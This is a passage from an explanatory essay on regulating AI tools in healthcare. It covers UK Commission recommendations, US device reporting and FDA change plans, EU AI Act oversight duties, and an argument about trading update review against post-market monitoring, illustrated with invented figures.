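Staged authorisation could cover interactions particularly well, because supervised use involves real staff and patients. But a tool might gain full authorisation at well-staffed hospitals where everyone knows they are taking part in a trial, and then be used on a ward with one nurse at night. The authorisation should therefore state the staffing and supervision under which the tool proved safe, because the regulator will have tested the tool only under those conditions.

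Publishing only incident counts could mislead the public about safety. The most widely used tools would look the most dangerous, and honest reporting would damage a company's reputation. Publishing the number of uses alongside the number of incidents would reduce the first problem but not the second.

The Commission's aims go beyond device approval, and HTN quotes it as wanting regulation to be "more proportionate, lifecycle-based, and system-wide". The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the Commission's remit also included clinical practice and the governance of health care organisations. But stronger powers over manufacturers won't increase the number of nurses or data analysts in a hospital. Jennifer Dixon, whose Health Foundation was the Commission's research partner, says in the MHRA's announcement that the real test is whether the NHS has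 the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Bone (2026), in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, quotes the government's promise of a "world-leading agile approach to AI device regulation". Accepting a recommendation doesn't by itself create a legal duty. As a practical step, the MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate AI devices, which will focus on surveillance after a device reaches the market.

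### American and European rules

American law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain events. Babic and colleagues explain that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. These rules go further than those in force during the Therac-25 accidents, when hospitals had no duty to report injuries. In principle, the current rules cover some interactions, since user error and poor labelling count as possible causes, but they work best when a single device visibly fails.

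The FDA can also approve a change plan in advance, which lets a manufacturer make specified updates while the agency keeps oversight. This suits software better than treating every version as a new product. But an update made under the plan might keep a model's accuracy within the agreed limits and still change the number of alarms on a ward, so the hospital would need its own check after each update.

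Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on changes to training data and the conditions of use, and check whether similar patients receive similar results. These reports would reveal some kinds of drift that MAUDE misses. But manufacturers may not know when a hospital's patients or workflow change, and so could not report it. The proposal also barely addresses whether staff act on the output.

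American hospitals have to do much of this monitoring and reporting themselves. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health-system group. The guidance addresses local governance, staff training, quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events, so it covers more of the clinical system than a device approval does. But it is voluntary, and a hospital with few resources can choose not to follow it.

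The European Union's AI Act places duties on both makers and users. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* explains that AI systems that qualify as medical devices generally count as high-risk, which adds requirements for risk management and monitoring to existing device law. The Act also requires makers to design for human oversight, names automation bias as a danger, and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. On paper, it therefore covers the link between software and clinician better than a rule about the product alone would. It does less to address whether the people assigned have enough time for oversight alongside their other patients.

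As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In spring 2026, an AuntMinnieEurope article described a proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus, to delay this until 2028, partly because the technical standards were unfinished. The article gives the earlier deadline as August 2026, but that was the Act's date for a different group of high-risk systems. In the meantime, existing medical device law still applies, and it requires manufacturers to issue safety notices when they correct a device.

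### The case against heavier duties

Delaying an update can also harm patients. If the update helps a tool find more strokes, some patients will get the older, worse version during each month of review. Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?* describes a petition to the FDA to replace repeated review of some radiology AI updates with ongoing oversight. Rad AI sells radiology software, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument still deserves a response.

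Suppose a supplier produces ten updates. Nine are improvements, and each prevents ten serious injuries a month. The tenth has a fault that causes 40 a month. A three-month review would catch the fault but delay the other nine:

| | Review every update for three months | No review; fault found after 12 months | No review; fault found after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries that the delayed updates would have prevented | 270 | 0 | 0 |
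| Injuries caused by the faulty update | 0 | 480 | 40 |
| Total | 270 | 480 | 40 |

Review is the better policy only if hospitals would take more than about seven months to find the fault. The numbers are invented, and they favour review by assuming that it catches every fault. In practice it would not, and it would be especially likely to miss faults that arise from the interaction between the software and the ward. The petition's approach could therefore save lives, provided that the monitoring exists and works before the reviews stop. The evidence El Arab and colleagues found gives little reason to assume that this condition would be met.

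Monitoring uses staff time that might otherwise go to treating patients or fixing known problems. A typical NHS trust has 49 digital tools, and spending half a day a month on each would take more than one full-time member of staff. Industry bodies quoted by the MHRA ask for rules that are proportionate and predictable, which is reasonable as long as "proportionate" refers to the danger to patients. A tool that books appointments doesn't need the same checks as one that sets insulin doses, though a booking tool that drops urgent referrals without anyone noticing would need close attention.

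Extra paperwork can also make safety worse if it replaces useful work. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported safety assessment for 71.8% of devices and no reported bias assessment for 91.3%. Regulators could get more from a few other duties than from requiring both documents for every device. These duties take little work once suppliers have built them into the software: count every use, record the version and threshold behind each output, and tell the hospital before either one changes. A hospital investigating the late antibiotics could then see that the alarms had tripled on the day of the update.
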